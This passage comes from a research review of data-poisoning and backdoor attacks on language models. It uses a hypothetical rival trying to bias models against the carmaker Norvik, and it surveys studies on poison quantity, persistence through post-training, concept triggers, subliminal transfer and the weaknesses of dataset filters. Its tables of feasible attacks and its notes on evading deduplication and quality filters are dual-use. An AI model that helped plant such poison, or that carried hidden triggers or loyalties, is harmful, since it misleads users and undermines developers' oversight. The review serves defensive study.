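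Alyukov and colleagues give good reasons to doubt the 33% figure, but their test provides little evidence about training. A citation shows what a chatbot found by search, but a model could repeat a claim it learned in training without citing anything. Only 4 of the 34 answers with Pravda links used them to support a false claim, so at least 17 of the 21 false answers had some other basis, which could have been another website, the training data or a simple mistake. Grooming also need not affect a wide range of prompts, although the researchers assume it would. Poison on an obscure subject faces less competition from unpoisoned text, so an effect of training would be easiest to find with narrow prompts.

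Common Crawl had only 37 articles from Pravda's English site five months before the test, so models trained on earlier releases got almost no Pravda articles from it. The results therefore can't rule out an effect on later models. A better test would use the same questions with search switched off and compare models trained before and after the articles entered the crawl.

### State media in training data

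The strongest evidence that organised messaging affects models through training comes from a study of Chinese state media. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, collected 530,694 newspaper articles that followed central government scripts and 198,872 from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches official ideology. They searched for similar text in the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training dataset derived from Common Crawl. They compared documents by their five-word sequences, according to their project page, *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?*

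More than 3.1 million documents matched, which is 1.64% of the Chinese total and about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. The share ranged from 3.28% to 23.98% among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions. To check whether commercial models, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus, had been trained on such text, Waight and colleagues gave them the first ten words of distinctive 20-word phrases from state media. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, a rate at least as high as for phrases typical of general Chinese web text.

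Waight and colleagues also tested whether this material changes a model's answers. They continued pretraining Llama 2 13B on scripted articles, gave it standard post-training in English, and asked it in Chinese about Chinese politics. After 6,400 articles, its answers were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no change. State-controlled news without a script had a weaker effect, and ordinary Chinese web text had the weakest. Part of the shift therefore came from training on Chinese text of any kind, but the scripted articles added to it.

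In this experiment, the model trained on thousands of scripted articles in a row. In a real pretraining set, they would be scattered among billions of other documents, so the 80% figure does not indicate how far state media has shifted any commercial model. The evidence from commercial models is less direct. When Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same questions about China in Chinese and in English, human raters found the Chinese answer more favourable to the government 75.3% of the time. For questions not about China, they chose the Chinese answer about half the time. A comparison of 37 countries found that where the press is less free, models tend to be more favourable to the government in the country's own language. Censorship that removes criticism from the web could produce the same patterns, or so could differences in what people write in each language.

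Waight and colleagues believe that the influence so far has been indirect and unintentional. If they're right, it doesn't count as data poisoning, because that requires an attacker. But the resulting behaviour still fits Min and colleagues' definition of a semantic backdoor, with questions in Chinese about China's government as the trigger and favourable answers as the target. A government that controls newspapers can have the same message printed hundreds of thousands of times, a scale that a carmaker's rival could hardly match.

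Developers would also struggle to exclude such text by blocking certain websites. Only 12% of the matching documents in CulturaX came from a known government or news domain; other sites had copied the rest. In *SWARM*, Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues (2026) asked trained coders to label 2,183 search results in nine languages for Russian propaganda. A blocklist of known propaganda outlets missed most of the documents that supported a propaganda narrative, since many were on mainstream sites.

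## How much poison is needed and which attacks are feasible

If the rival's pages about Norvik get past the crawlers and filters, there must still be enough of them to affect the model. Earlier studies of pretraining measured poison as a share of the training data, such as 0.1% of tokens. Larger models train on more text, so if an attack's success depends on that share, attackers need more poison for each new generation of models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether success depends on the number of poisoned documents instead.

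### 250 documents and a nonsense string

Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and on twice that amount. The backdoor made a model write gibberish after a nonsense string. Each poisoned document began with an ordinary passage, followed by the string and several hundred random tokens, for an average length of 1,680 tokens. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 of these documents through the training data and trained three models for each combination of settings, 72 in all.

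They added the string to 300 test prompts and measured how much the perplexity of the model's output rose. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack, because the text is then noticeably garbled. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training for every model size. With 100 documents, the attack failed.

The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest model. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text but was no harder to poison, probably because larger models learn more from each example, which makes up for the dilution.

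Souly and colleagues found the same result with a second backdoor. They resumed training Pythia 6.9B, an open model, on text that switches from English to German after a trigger. When they varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5% of examples, the attack success rate still depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. Each poisoned example was less effective when many were packed into one training step, perhaps because the model needs several successive parameter updates to learn the behaviour.

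In fine-tuning, the number of poisoned examples needed also stayed about the same across dataset sizes. GPT-3.5 Turbo learned to switch to German in more than 80% of triggered answers after 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total. But the number depends on other training settings, such as the learning rate (the size of each parameter adjustment). With 1,000 examples in total, the attack needed 20 poisoned examples at the highest learning rate and 90 at the lowest.

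The models in the main experiment trained on at most 260 billion tokens, whereas pretraining datasets for commercial models contain trillions. Applying the 250-document result to commercial models is therefore an extrapolation. Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the study, also limits the finding to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors".

### Which backdoors survived post-training

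Souly and colleagues tested post-training on the backdoor that switches to German, but not on the gibberish models. They fine-tuned the poisoned GPT-3.5 Turbo on German questions with English answers, and about 100 of these reduced the attack success rate to below 30%. Similar training reduced it almost to zero in Pythia. The test was easy for the defender because the examples taught the model the opposite of the payload, and a developer who doesn't know the payload couldn't choose such examples.

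Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) ran a more realistic test in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*. They trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, then fine-tuned them on clean examples of helpful and safe answers and trained them on clean preference data. The poisoned documents imitated chats in five existing chatbots' formats, none of which the finished models used.

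With 0.1% of tokens poisoned, the gibberish backdoor survived all of this and worked on up to 100% of triggered prompts. It still had a clear effect at 0.001%, or one million tokens, which is more than twice as many as in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. A backdoor that made the model repeat its confidential instructions also survived, and in models with more than a billion parameters it extracted more text than a hand-written attack on a clean model.

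A third backdoor, meant to make the model comply with harmful requests, did not survive safety training. Safety training directly opposes this behaviour by giving the model many examples of refusing such requests, whereas it contains nothing about producing gibberish after a nonsense string. The trigger still often made the model produce incoherent text, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that their models were not capable enough to learn the full behaviour.

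### When clean documents compete

Almost nobody else writes about a nonsense string, so 250 poisoned documents can be all the evidence a model has about what follows it. A company is different. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that the training data contains m clean documents about Norvik and the rival adds n poisoned ones. The poisoned share of everything the model reads about Norvik is

$$s = \frac{n}{n+m}$$

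With 20,000 clean documents about Norvik and 250 poisoned ones, the poisoned share s is about 1.2%. If the developer collects ten times as much text and Norvik's coverage grows in proportion, the same 250 documents bring s to only about 0.12%. For an obscure firm with 50 clean documents, s would be 83%.

This calculation wrongly assumes that all documents have equal influence. A report on Norvik's share price neither supports nor contradicts a claim about its brakes, so the number of clean documents that compete with the poisoned ones could be far below 20,000. Larger models may also learn enough from each poisoned document to offset the extra clean text, as they did with the nonsense string.

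The clearest evidence for competition comes from Yan and colleagues' Virtual Prompt Injection experiments, in which adding ordinary examples about Joe Biden weakened the attack while the number of poisoned examples stayed the same. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) studied competition between true and false statements more directly in *Layer of Truth*. They continued pretraining four Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on text about 52 simple facts, such as which animal is fastest. They wrote a true version and a plausible false version of each fact in several styles, from social media posts to encyclopedia entries.

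When 10% of the statements were false, the models gave the false answer 5% to 9% of the time. At 50% false, they gave it 27% to 33% of the time, and at 90% or more, over 55% of the time. The paper's abstract gives "over 55%" for all shares from 50% up, but the paper's own results contradict this. If Norvik's case followed the same pattern, a 1.2% share would change very few answers, and the rival would need about 2,200 documents to reach even a 10% share.

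However, Churina and colleagues kept the corpus size fixed, so raising the share of false statements also raised their number, and we can't tell from the results which was responsible. The models also trained only on these 52 facts, so the false statements were far more concentrated than they would be in a web crawl.

Poisoning shifted models more on common, concrete facts than on specialised or dated ones, although the models had presumably read the common facts far more often in their original pretraining. This suggests that well-covered subjects are not necessarily the safest. One possible explanation is that a model starts with a stronger preference for the right answer on a common fact, so that preference can drop further.

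An image generator can be poisoned with few pictures because many words appear in only a small number of training captions, which leaves few clean pictures to outweigh the poisoned ones. Shan and colleagues exploited this in *Nightshade* (2023), a tool that lets artists alter their pictures before posting them. An altered picture of a dog still looks like a dog to a person, but a model trained on it learns to associate the word "dog" with the features of something else, such as a cat. Fewer than 100 altered pictures were enough to corrupt what the generator Stable Diffusion XL drew for one prompt. The damage spread to related words such as "puppy", so the model had learned more than a link to one word.

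Developers have since gained a defence against tools such as Nightshade. In *LightShed* (2025), Foerster and colleagues trained a program to recognise pictures altered by these tools and remove much of the alteration. The program relies on a pattern that the alteration leaves in the pixels, and a slanted sentence about Norvik contains no such pattern.

### Preferences between companies

To show that a concept trigger also needs a constant number of poisoned documents, researchers would have to keep the poisoned documents about a subject the same while enlarging the clean corpus. Souly and colleagues ran this test only with fixed strings as triggers. The closest evidence on concepts comes from two experiments in which models learned to prefer one company over another.

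Zhang and colleagues tested one attack without a trigger alongside three with triggers. They chose 50 pairs of competing products or companies and 50 factual comparisons, such as which of two mountains is taller. The poisoned chats always favoured the same side of each comparison, which for the factual ones was the wrong side. For each comparison, they used 40 questions in training and kept 10 for testing. They then checked whether the model assigned a higher probability to an answer favouring the attacker's choice than to one favouring the alternative.

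After post-training, the poisoned models favoured the attacker's side more often than clean models did, for both products and facts. If the poison was divided equally, each of the 100 comparisons received about a million tokens, or 0.001% of the training data. An attacker with a single target might therefore need less than the 0.1% used in total, but Zhang and colleagues did not try lower rates for this attack. Their test measured only which of two prepared sentences the model gave a higher probability, so a shift from slightly below even odds to slightly above them could change the result without changing the model's written answers much.

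Graf and colleagues reused three of the pairs (Citroën and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, Pfizer and Moderna) and tested models of five sizes. They trained each model on about 40 tokens per parameter. The poison was 40 short texts about one pair, repeated until they made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the tokens. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on clean chat and safety data.

Clean models preferred the attacker's company in 51% to 57% of the tests. The table shows how many percentage points the poison added, before and after fine-tuning.

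| Parameters | 0.001% of tokens | 0.01% of tokens | 0.1% of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0, then 1.8 | 9.5, then 5.5 | 18.6, then 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7, then 3.1 | 16.0, then 5.3 | 20.1, then 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5, then 4.2 | 15.1, then 2.9 | 19.6, then 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1, then 1.5 | 17.6, then 2.7 | 20.7, then 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2, then 2.3 | 18.7, then 3.3 | 19.0, then 2.6 |

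Before fine-tuning, the number of poisoned tokens predicts the effect better than the poisoning rate does. The 65-million-parameter model at 0.01% and the 709-million-parameter model at 0.001% were each trained on 260,000 to 285,000 poisoned tokens. Their preferences shifted by 9.5 and 11.1 points, although the larger model was trained on about 11 times as much clean text. With ten times as much poison in each, the shifts were 18.6 and 17.6 points. The match is looser elsewhere, such as at 0.5 to 0.6 million poisoned tokens, where the 150-million-parameter model shifted by 16.0 points and the largest model by 11.2.

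The pattern is some evidence that a near-constant amount of poison can also be enough to tie a concept to a chosen output, although Graf and colleagues did not design their experiment to test this, and it covers only three pairs of companies. It suggests that the calculation for Norvik overstates how much clean documents protect a model, at least for direct comparisons between two companies, which ordinary text about either of them may rarely make.

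Fine-tuning removed most of this effect in the larger models. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the smallest model kept about 40% of its shift, while the two largest kept less than 15%. At the two lower rates, the smallest kept about 60%, while the two largest kept between 14% and 21%. The larger model therefore ended up less biased for the same number of poisoned tokens. With about 270,000 poisoned tokens, the smaller model kept a shift of 5.5 points and the larger one kept 1.5.

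The format of the poison also mattered after fine-tuning. The figures in the table come from texts that label the speakers as user and assistant, which a filter could easily find. Graf and colleagues also tried texts without labels, which are closer to normal web comments. These worked almost as well before fine-tuning, but afterwards they had no effect on the largest model (a shift of −0.3 points).

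These results are hard to reconcile with Zhang and colleagues' finding that preferences survive in models of up to 7 billion parameters. At 0.1% poisoning, Graf and colleagues trained their largest model on about 52 million poisoned tokens for a single pair, far more than the roughly one million per comparison that Zhang and colleagues used, so a lack of poison can't explain why that model's preference faded. The two teams also used different post-training data, and Zhang and colleagues taught 100 preferences at once. Either difference could have affected the results.

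### From a false claim to other answers and decisions

Medical misinformation may be the most serious use of this kind of poison. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), Alber and colleagues replaced 0.001% of training tokens with false medical claims. Clinicians who did not know which model wrote each passage judged that the poisoned models were more likely to write harmful medical text. Yet these models scored as well as clean models on standard medical tests.

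A model that repeats a false claim when asked about it may not act on it elsewhere. Churina and colleagues report that their poisoned models became worse at commonsense reasoning but changed little on tests of safe behaviour. They also report that the false answers carried over only partly into other languages. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation without Triggers*, designed an experiment to test whether a falsehood that a model gives as a direct answer also affects its decisions.

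Researchers trained eight existing models, with 0.5 to 48 billion parameters, on false statements about the capitals of several countries, such as "Berlin is the capital of France", using 1,000 statements per country. The control models received the same text with the true capitals. A fixed program then used a model's answers to pick a country's capital from eight cards with city names. It asked the model seven yes-or-no questions, each about whether the capital was among four of the cities, and chose the card that best fitted the answers.

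When Tian and Rizoiu compared the two capitals directly, the poisoned models preferred the false one 95.8% to 100% of the time. In the card game, the program picked the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than it did with the control models. Part of this gap arises because the program can recover from one wrong answer. But individual answers also changed less than the direct comparison suggests. On questions that separated the true capital from the false one, the smallest model favoured the false side 42.4% of the time, compared with 27% to 29% for the controls.

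The poison also caused mistakes with no obvious link to the planted capital. With Gemma 2 9B, the program's accuracy fell by 26.4 points, while picks of the false capital rose by only 10.3 points. The program can pick a third city when some of the model's answers fit the true capital and others fit the false one. In the Norvik case, a model might tell customers that the cars are unsafe and still recommend them for a company fleet, or give a muddled recommendation that favours neither Norvik nor its rival.

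Tian and Rizoiu also used real misinformation from Facebook posts about the 2019–20 Australian bushfires. The posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 arsonists. In fact, 183 people faced legal action over fires of all kinds, and police had charged 24 of them with deliberately lighting fires. They continued training a Qwen3.5 model on data that included 100 passages drawn from the posts, or 1.76% of the training tokens, and then asked it for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires.

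The model mentioned arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 after training on corrected posts and 1 after training on unrelated text. Thirteen of the 15 were answers to prompts that did not mention arson. The subject of the fires was enough to bring up the claim, so the subject acted as a concept trigger, although nobody had deliberately planted one. Only 7 of the 15 gave the number 183, and others invented smaller figures.

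In a further test, Tian and Rizoiu varied the number and the wording separately. Passages about arrests for arson led to the same claim in 58.3% of answers with the correct number, 24, and in 66.7% with the false number, 183. Passages about charges never led to it with either number. So the false relationship between the people and the fires did not depend on the false number.

Correcting a poisoned model's facts did not always correct its decisions. In one experiment, the researchers trained poisoned models on the true capitals until they preferred the right answer in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons. Their accuracy in the card game was still only 10.8%, slightly below the 12.5% expected from random picks, while clean models with the same extra training reached 88.4%. This was the most extreme result, and accuracy after correction was 82.7% when the original poison had added false statements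 beside the true ones instead of replacing them. The milder result is more relevant to the web, where a rival's claims would normally appear beside true ones.

### Why larger models gave opposite results

Results conflict on whether larger models are easier to poison. In Graf and colleagues' experiments, the preference for a company mostly faded in larger models, whereas the download command that Hu and colleagues planted in a command-line agent became more reliable as the models grew.

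The two results conflict less than they seem to. Before fine-tuning, Graf and colleagues' larger models also learned more from the same poisoning rate, at least at the lowest rate, where the shift rose from 3.0 to 11.2 points. The results differ on how much of the effect remains after post-training, and several differences between the experiments could explain this.

The content of post-training is the most plausible of these explanations. Chat and safety data may include balanced answers to product comparison questions, which would weaken a preference for one company. Hu and colleagues' command-line data probably contained little about file paths that name Anthropic. A larger model that learns more from poisoned examples would also learn more from examples that contradict them, so size could help the attacker in one experiment and the defender in the other.

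The training settings differed too. Graf and colleagues fine-tuned all five sizes with the same learning rate. Developers usually choose lower rates for larger models, so the fixed rate may have erased more of what the larger ones had learned. Hu and colleagues trained every size on the same 100 billion tokens, so their smallest model was trained on as much poison as their largest. They also measured success over 32 attempts, whereas Graf and colleagues compared the probabilities of two sentences.

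Researchers could settle this by planting both payloads in the same models and giving those models the same post-training. Until then, it is not safe to assume that larger models are generally easier to poison or that post-training generally protects them.

### What an outsider could do by posting on the web

For an outsider, the feasibility of an attack depends heavily on whether it requires a fixed share of the training data or a fixed amount. Suppose the rival posts comments of about 38 words (roughly 50 tokens), and 0.13% of attempts end up in the training data, as Graf and colleagues estimated. To supply 0.1% of a trillion-token corpus, the rival would need 20 million surviving comments and would have to try posting on about 15 billion pages, several times as many as one Common Crawl release contains.

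If about 280,000 tokens were enough at any scale, the rival would need some 5,600 surviving comments and would have to try to comment on about 4 million pages. A spam campaign of that size is large but possible. The rival would probably gain little from it, because the same amount of poison left a shift of 1.5 points in the 709-million-parameter model after fine-tuning.

Zhang and colleagues argue that an attacker could poison 0.1% of a model's training data because well-timed edits could poison 6.5% of Wikipedia, which made up 4.3% of the training data for one open model. Multiplying the two percentages gives almost 0.3% of that dataset, but Wikipedia's limits on editing rule out an attack on that scale.

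An outsider who publishes on their own websites avoids the limit on length. The 250 documents in the gibberish experiment would fit on a single small site. This kind of poison has the best evidence of working in small amounts, but it is also the easiest to filter out, since it consists largely of random tokens that quality filters are likely to reject. Slanted prose about a company is much more likely to pass, as the tests of filtering and rewriting showed, but it has the weakest evidence of surviving post-training.

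The table compares the main attacks. The amounts listed had an effect in experiments, but smaller amounts might also work.

| Attack | Access needed | Amount | Training stage tested | Survival of post-training | Would posting on the web suffice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a nonsense string (Souly and colleagues; Zhang and colleagues) | Adding text to pretraining data | 250 documents, or 420,000 tokens | Pretraining from scratch | Yes, with one million tokens or more | Possibly, but filters are likely to catch random tokens, and the attacker must still deliver the string |
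| Download command after a company's file path (Hu and colleagues) | Adding text to pretraining data | 0.1% of tokens, or 100 million | Pretraining from scratch | Yes, and more strongly in larger models | The prose could pass filters, but the amount is probably out of reach |
| Preference for one company (Zhang and colleagues; Graf and colleagues) | Adding text to pretraining data | 0.001% to 0.1% of tokens | Pretraining from scratch | Yes in one study, very little in the larger models of the other | Perhaps for a slight bias; a strong one is unproven |
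| False fact (Churina and colleagues; Tian and Rizoiu) | Adding text to the data used to update a model | Half or more of the statements about the fact, or 1,000 statements | Continued pretraining | Unclear, because the poison came after the model's original training | Possibly, if a developer updates the model on new web text in which the claim is very common |
| Corrupted image prompt (Nightshade) | Posting altered pictures with captions | Under 100 pictures | Continued training of an image generator | Does not apply | Yes in principle, if the developer collects the pictures and does not detect the alteration |
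| Slanted answers on a topic (Yan and colleagues) | Adding examples to post-training data | 52 to 520 examples | Fine-tuning | The poison enters at this stage | No, unless a developer adopts a dataset that the attacker published |
| Trigger-free poison for a classifier (Xue and colleagues) | Adding examples to fine-tuning data, with a copy or close relative of the model | 50 examples | Fine-tuning | The poison enters at this stage | No |
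| Trigger-free secret response (Bouaziz and colleagues) | Adding text to pretraining data, with a similar model to design it | Under 0.005% of tokens | Pretraining from scratch | Not tested | Unlikely, because a standard quality filter rated all of the poison as poor |
| Fixed phrase for pictures of a concept (Shen and colleagues) | Control of the training process | 1% of examples | Fine-tuning | The poison enters at this stage | No |

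## Searching the dataset for poisoned documents

A developer can audit its dataset for poison before training, usually by scoring every document and discarding the most suspicious ones. Researchers designed most of these scores for token triggers, because a nonsense string makes a document look odd, whereas a false report about Norvik's brakes can look exactly like a true one.

### Rare strings, perplexity and loss

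The simplest check is to compare word frequencies. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) flagged training examples containing words that were much more common in a suspect dataset than in a reference dataset. On a published attack that inserts a made-up word, this filter found every poisoned example and flagged no clean ones. The name "Norvik" gives no such signal, because clean documents also contain it and its count rises whenever the company launches a car.

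Perplexity filters discard text to which a language model assigns a low probability. Adding a nonsense string to an ordinary sentence raises its perplexity, but slanted text can still have low perplexity if it is fluent. Wu and colleagues tested such a filter on the three backdoors they had planted in fine-tuning data, using GPT-2 to score each input.

They also ranked the examples by loss, a defence from the paper that used "James Bond" as a trigger. The defender trains a model on the suspect data, then discards the examples whose answers still have a high loss. The idea is that poisoned answers contradict the rest of the data, so they should be harder to fit.

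The table gives the results as AUROC, the probability that a filter rates a randomly chosen poisoned example as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect filter has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

| Task | Trigger | Median perplexity: clean, poisoned | AUROC, perplexity | AUROC, loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice exam | Format of the answer labels | 24.65, 20.70 | 0.414 | 0.029 |
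| Sentiment of tweets | Text about AI | 233.11, 59.01 | 0.098 | 0.000 |
| Open questions | Preventing self-harm or overdoses | 92.39, 34.76 | 0.084 | 0.000 |

All six AUROC values are below 0.5, so both checks tended to rate the poisoned examples as less suspicious than the clean ones. With false alarms limited to 5%, the perplexity filter found 2.8% of the poisoned exam questions and none of the other poisoned examples. The loss ranking failed because the model had already learned the backdoors by the time Wu and colleagues measured the loss. A rule such as "every text about AI is negative" is easier to learn than real sentiment.

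An AUROC near 0 is as informative as one near 1, since the defender can reverse the ranking. With the ranking reversed, perplexity would score 0.902 and 0.916 on the two topic triggers, and loss would score at least 0.971 on all three backdoors. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that filtering in the opposite direction may help. Their results show that the standard filters rank this kind of poison as less suspicious than clean data, not that the two are indistinguishable.

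A defender who doesn't know what kind of poison to expect has to choose in advance which end of the ranking to remove, or remove both. Removing the most fluent and most easily learned text would discard much of what a developer wants to keep. Loss ranking also suits fine-tuning better than pretraining, where a model may train on each document only once.

### Outliers and duplicates

Anomaly detectors learn what typical examples look like and flag the ones that differ most. Many work on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's content. These detectors suit attacks in which a strange string or payload separates the poisoned examples from the rest.

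Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, tested such detectors on poison organised by topic. Their attacker contributes to a crowdsourced fine-tuning dataset and wants the finished model to reveal other people's contributions. Each poisoned example pairs a request for a question on a named topic, such as matrices, with an ordinary question on that topic. Training on these pairs makes the model more likely to reproduce the questions that other contributors submitted.

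Furukawa and Oprea mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 benign ones. They ran three anomaly detectors on the requests alone, the answers alone, and both together, and had a language model judge the quality and safety of each pair. Five of these ten tests found no poisoned examples. The best detector, run only on the answers, found 38.8% of the poisoned examples, but 63% of the examples it flagged were clean. The language-model judge found 4.1% of the poisoned examples.

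Each poisoned example was a plausible maths exercise, so these detectors had little to find. But all the poisoned requests followed the same template, so grouping requests by their opening words might have exposed them. An anomaly detector can miss a pattern like this because repetition makes the examples look typical. The attacker could respond to grouping by varying the wording.

Deduplication can weaken an attack that pastes the same passage into the data many times. It is less useful against the documents Souly and colleagues used for their gibberish backdoor, which combined different ordinary passages and random tokens and shared little besides the trigger. In the simulated comment campaign by Graf and colleagues, deduplication did not change how many poisoned pages survived. The filter compared whole documents, and each comment was only a small part of a different page. Norvik's rival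 could also have a language model word every comment differently, since only the claim about the cars has to stay the same.

### Quality filters and language-model judges

Curation pipelines use quality filters to remove badly written or badly formatted text. Zhang and colleagues, who traced a tarpit's output into FineWeb, tested whether these filters also remove poison. They ran three published sets of poisoned examples through the filters, each alongside its clean originals. The sets consisted of film reviews with a rare trigger word, computer code, and preference data with a fixed trigger word.

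Survival rates for poisoned and clean versions never differed by more than 6.4 percentage points, and in some pipelines the poisoned versions survived at a higher rate. For the film reviews, the poisoned versions' survival rate was 3.4 points lower, entirely because of a perplexity filter that the published pipelines don't include. None of the poison used concept triggers, so the results show that ordinary curation misses even the kinds of poison that should be easier to find.

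Poison Fountain, the service that feeds deliberate errors to crawlers, is a better test of content. Zhang and colleagues had three people check 322 of its documents, and 68% contained errors such as invented facts or broken program logic. The curation pipeline for StarCoder2, a family of code models, still kept 93.6% of the service's code, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub.

The three pipelines kept 0.1%, 13.0% and 50.8% of the service's prose. Most of the removals came from a rule about how many words contain a letter, which removed genuine technical documentation even more often. A learned quality classifier passed 42.6% of the service's prose but only 11.2% of real English pages from the raw crawl. In a separate test on nonsense from a tarpit, changing only the page format cut the share that one pipeline kept from 91.9% to zero. These filters measure how a document is presented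 and formatted, so a well-formatted false document about Norvik would do well on them.

A language-model judge can at least assess what a document claims. Zhang and colleagues gave six models the same instructions as their human annotators. The models' agreement with the human verdicts ranged from 0.16 to 0.57 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, while the humans' agreement with one another was 0.92 on a similar scale. Errors in code can often be found by reading the code, but to judge a claim about brake failures, a model would have to know whether Norvik's brakes fail, and the honest documents it could learn this from may be few or recent.

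### Rewriting every document

A developer can also rewrite the whole dataset without trying to find the poison. When Graf and colleagues tested this, poison meant to make a model write gibberish survived in 1.2% of pages, and poison meant to make it repeat its instructions survived in 1.0%. Claims that one company is better than another survived in about two-thirds.

Rewriting may still weaken those claims. Only 34.3% of pages kept both the claim and its question-and-answer layout. In the training experiments by Graf and colleagues, claims in that layout had a small effect on the largest model after fine-tuning, while claims without it had none. They measured what remained in the rewritten text but did not train models on it.

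Wu and colleagues put four kinds of trigger into exam questions, had three language models generate new questions from them, and trained models on the results. Rare tokens never survived the rewriting. Invisible characters, which had worked as a trigger 86.4% of the time before rewriting, survived in at most 0.8% of the new questions. When the trigger was the subject of AI, at least 99.58% of the new questions were still about AI, and a model trained on them produced the payload for 99.6% of test questions about AI.

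The rewriting model also has to be trustworthy. In *AI Integrity*, a policy report on backdoors and models secretly loyal to an attacker, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) warn that a compromised model could pass on its loyalties through training data it generates.

### A defender who knows the method

*Phantom Transfer* tests how much it helps a defender to know exactly what the attacker did. Draganov and colleagues adapted subliminal learning, instructing the teacher model, usually Gemma 3, to love a target such as the United Kingdom and to answer Alpaca's 52,000 training requests briefly. They then deleted every example that matched any of about 100 patterns for references to the target, and every example in which GPT-5.1-mini detected positive feeling towards the target in any of three readings.

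The remaining data looked like a dataset for teaching a model to be concise. Models fine-tuned on it often named the target when asked for their favourite country, religion or leader, whereas models trained on clean, brief answers almost never did. Unlike ordinary subliminal learning, the attack did not need closely related models, since answers written by Gemma also influenced GPT-4.1.

The word-count filter and the language-model judge flagged at most 5.8% of the poisoned examples. They flagged 3.6% and 7.8% of a clean dataset, so they did no better than chance. This was true even when the judge was told the target, the method and which model wrote the answers.

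The table shows how often GPT-4.1 Mini named the target after training on data treated with each defence. The control removed 10% of the examples at random. The trained classifier was a small model trained on poisoned examples for the same four targets.

| Target | Random removal | Informed judge | Trained classifier | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 66% | 46% | 34% | 32% |
| Ronald Reagan | 78% | 68% | 56% | 24% |
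| Joseph Stalin | 59% | 55% | 0% | 22% |
| United Kingdom | 36% | 32% | 36% | 52% |

Draganov and colleagues describe the reductions from paraphrasing as marginal, but paraphrasing more than halved the rate for three of the four targets in the table. The larger GPT-4.1 kept more of the preference, with its rate falling from 64% to 44% for Catholicism and from 80% to 60% for Reagan. Each figure comes from only about 50 questions, so a difference of ten points could easily be chance. Paraphrasing did not stop the attack, but it was probably the most useful defence in practice, because a real defender would not normally have examples of the poison to train a classifier on.

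Four detectors that search for outliers among embeddings also failed, leaving attack success rates between 30% and 82%. But these detectors look for a poisoned minority in mostly clean data, and every example in the datasets tested was poisoned. The test therefore shows little about how the detectors would perform on a large dataset with a small amount of this poison.

Such a small amount might not work anyway. When Draganov and colleagues mixed in clean examples, the effect depended on the share of poisoned examples, not their number. Poisoning 2,000 examples out of 5,000 worked as well as poisoning 4,000 out of 10,000. Someone who supplies a whole fine-tuning dataset could use this attack, but a person posting on the web could hardly reach such a share.

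Another version of the attack uses a concept as its trigger. The researchers told Gemma to favour Reagan when rewriting the requests and Catholicism when writing the answers. They then removed references to both and mixed the result with an equal number of clean examples. Models trained on the mixture named Catholicism as their favourite religion most often when the question mentioned Reagan, less often when it mentioned the United States, and least often when it mentioned an unrelated subject or none. Neither the informed judge nor paraphrasing removed the pattern. The attack worked much less well with Catholicism as the trigger and Reagan as the payload, so an attacker could not rely on every pairing of trigger and payload to work.

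The informed judge also worked against other covert attacks. It found every poisoned example in two datasets that Betley and colleagues used to study inductive backdoors, one containing facts about Hitler and the other Israeli dishes. Word counts found the Hitler examples but missed the dishes. In another test, a judge with the attacker's codebook removed all 1,035 examples that contained hidden messages and kept all 1,035 clean ones. Banerjee and Aarne write that they know of no technique for detecting inductive backdoors. That seems right for a defender who doesn't know what to look for, but these results suggest that a defender with a specific suspicion can do much better.

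### How rare poison defeats accurate filters

Even a very accurate filter produces mostly false alarms when poison is rare. Suppose a dataset has N documents, of which n are poisoned. The filter catches a share d of the poisoned documents and wrongly flags a share f of the clean ones. The poisoned share of everything it flags is then

$$\frac{dn}{dn+f(N-n)}$$

If a dataset of a billion documents contains 250 poisoned ones, a filter that catches 99% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of clean documents would flag about 248 poisoned documents and a million clean ones. Investigators would have to read roughly 4,000 flagged documents for each poisoned one they found. Without the filter, a random sample of 10,000 documents would have only a 0.25% chance of including even one poisoned document.

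The developer could instead delete the flagged documents without reading them. This would remove only 0.1% of the dataset and leave two or three poisoned documents. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, even 100 poisoned documents were too few to plant the gibberish backdoor. A filter this accurate would therefore be a good defence, although the developer would learn little about who had attacked or why.

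None of the filters above came close to these rates on concept triggers without advance knowledge of the attack or a reversed ranking. The best detector in Furukawa and Oprea's test caught 38.8% of the poison and flagged roughly 1.3% of clean examples. At those rates, a developer with a billion documents would discard about 13 million clean ones and miss 153 of the 250 poisoned ones.

The attacker can also add more poison. To leave no more than 100 poisoned documents, a filter needs a detection rate of at least

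$$d = 1-\frac{100}{n}$$

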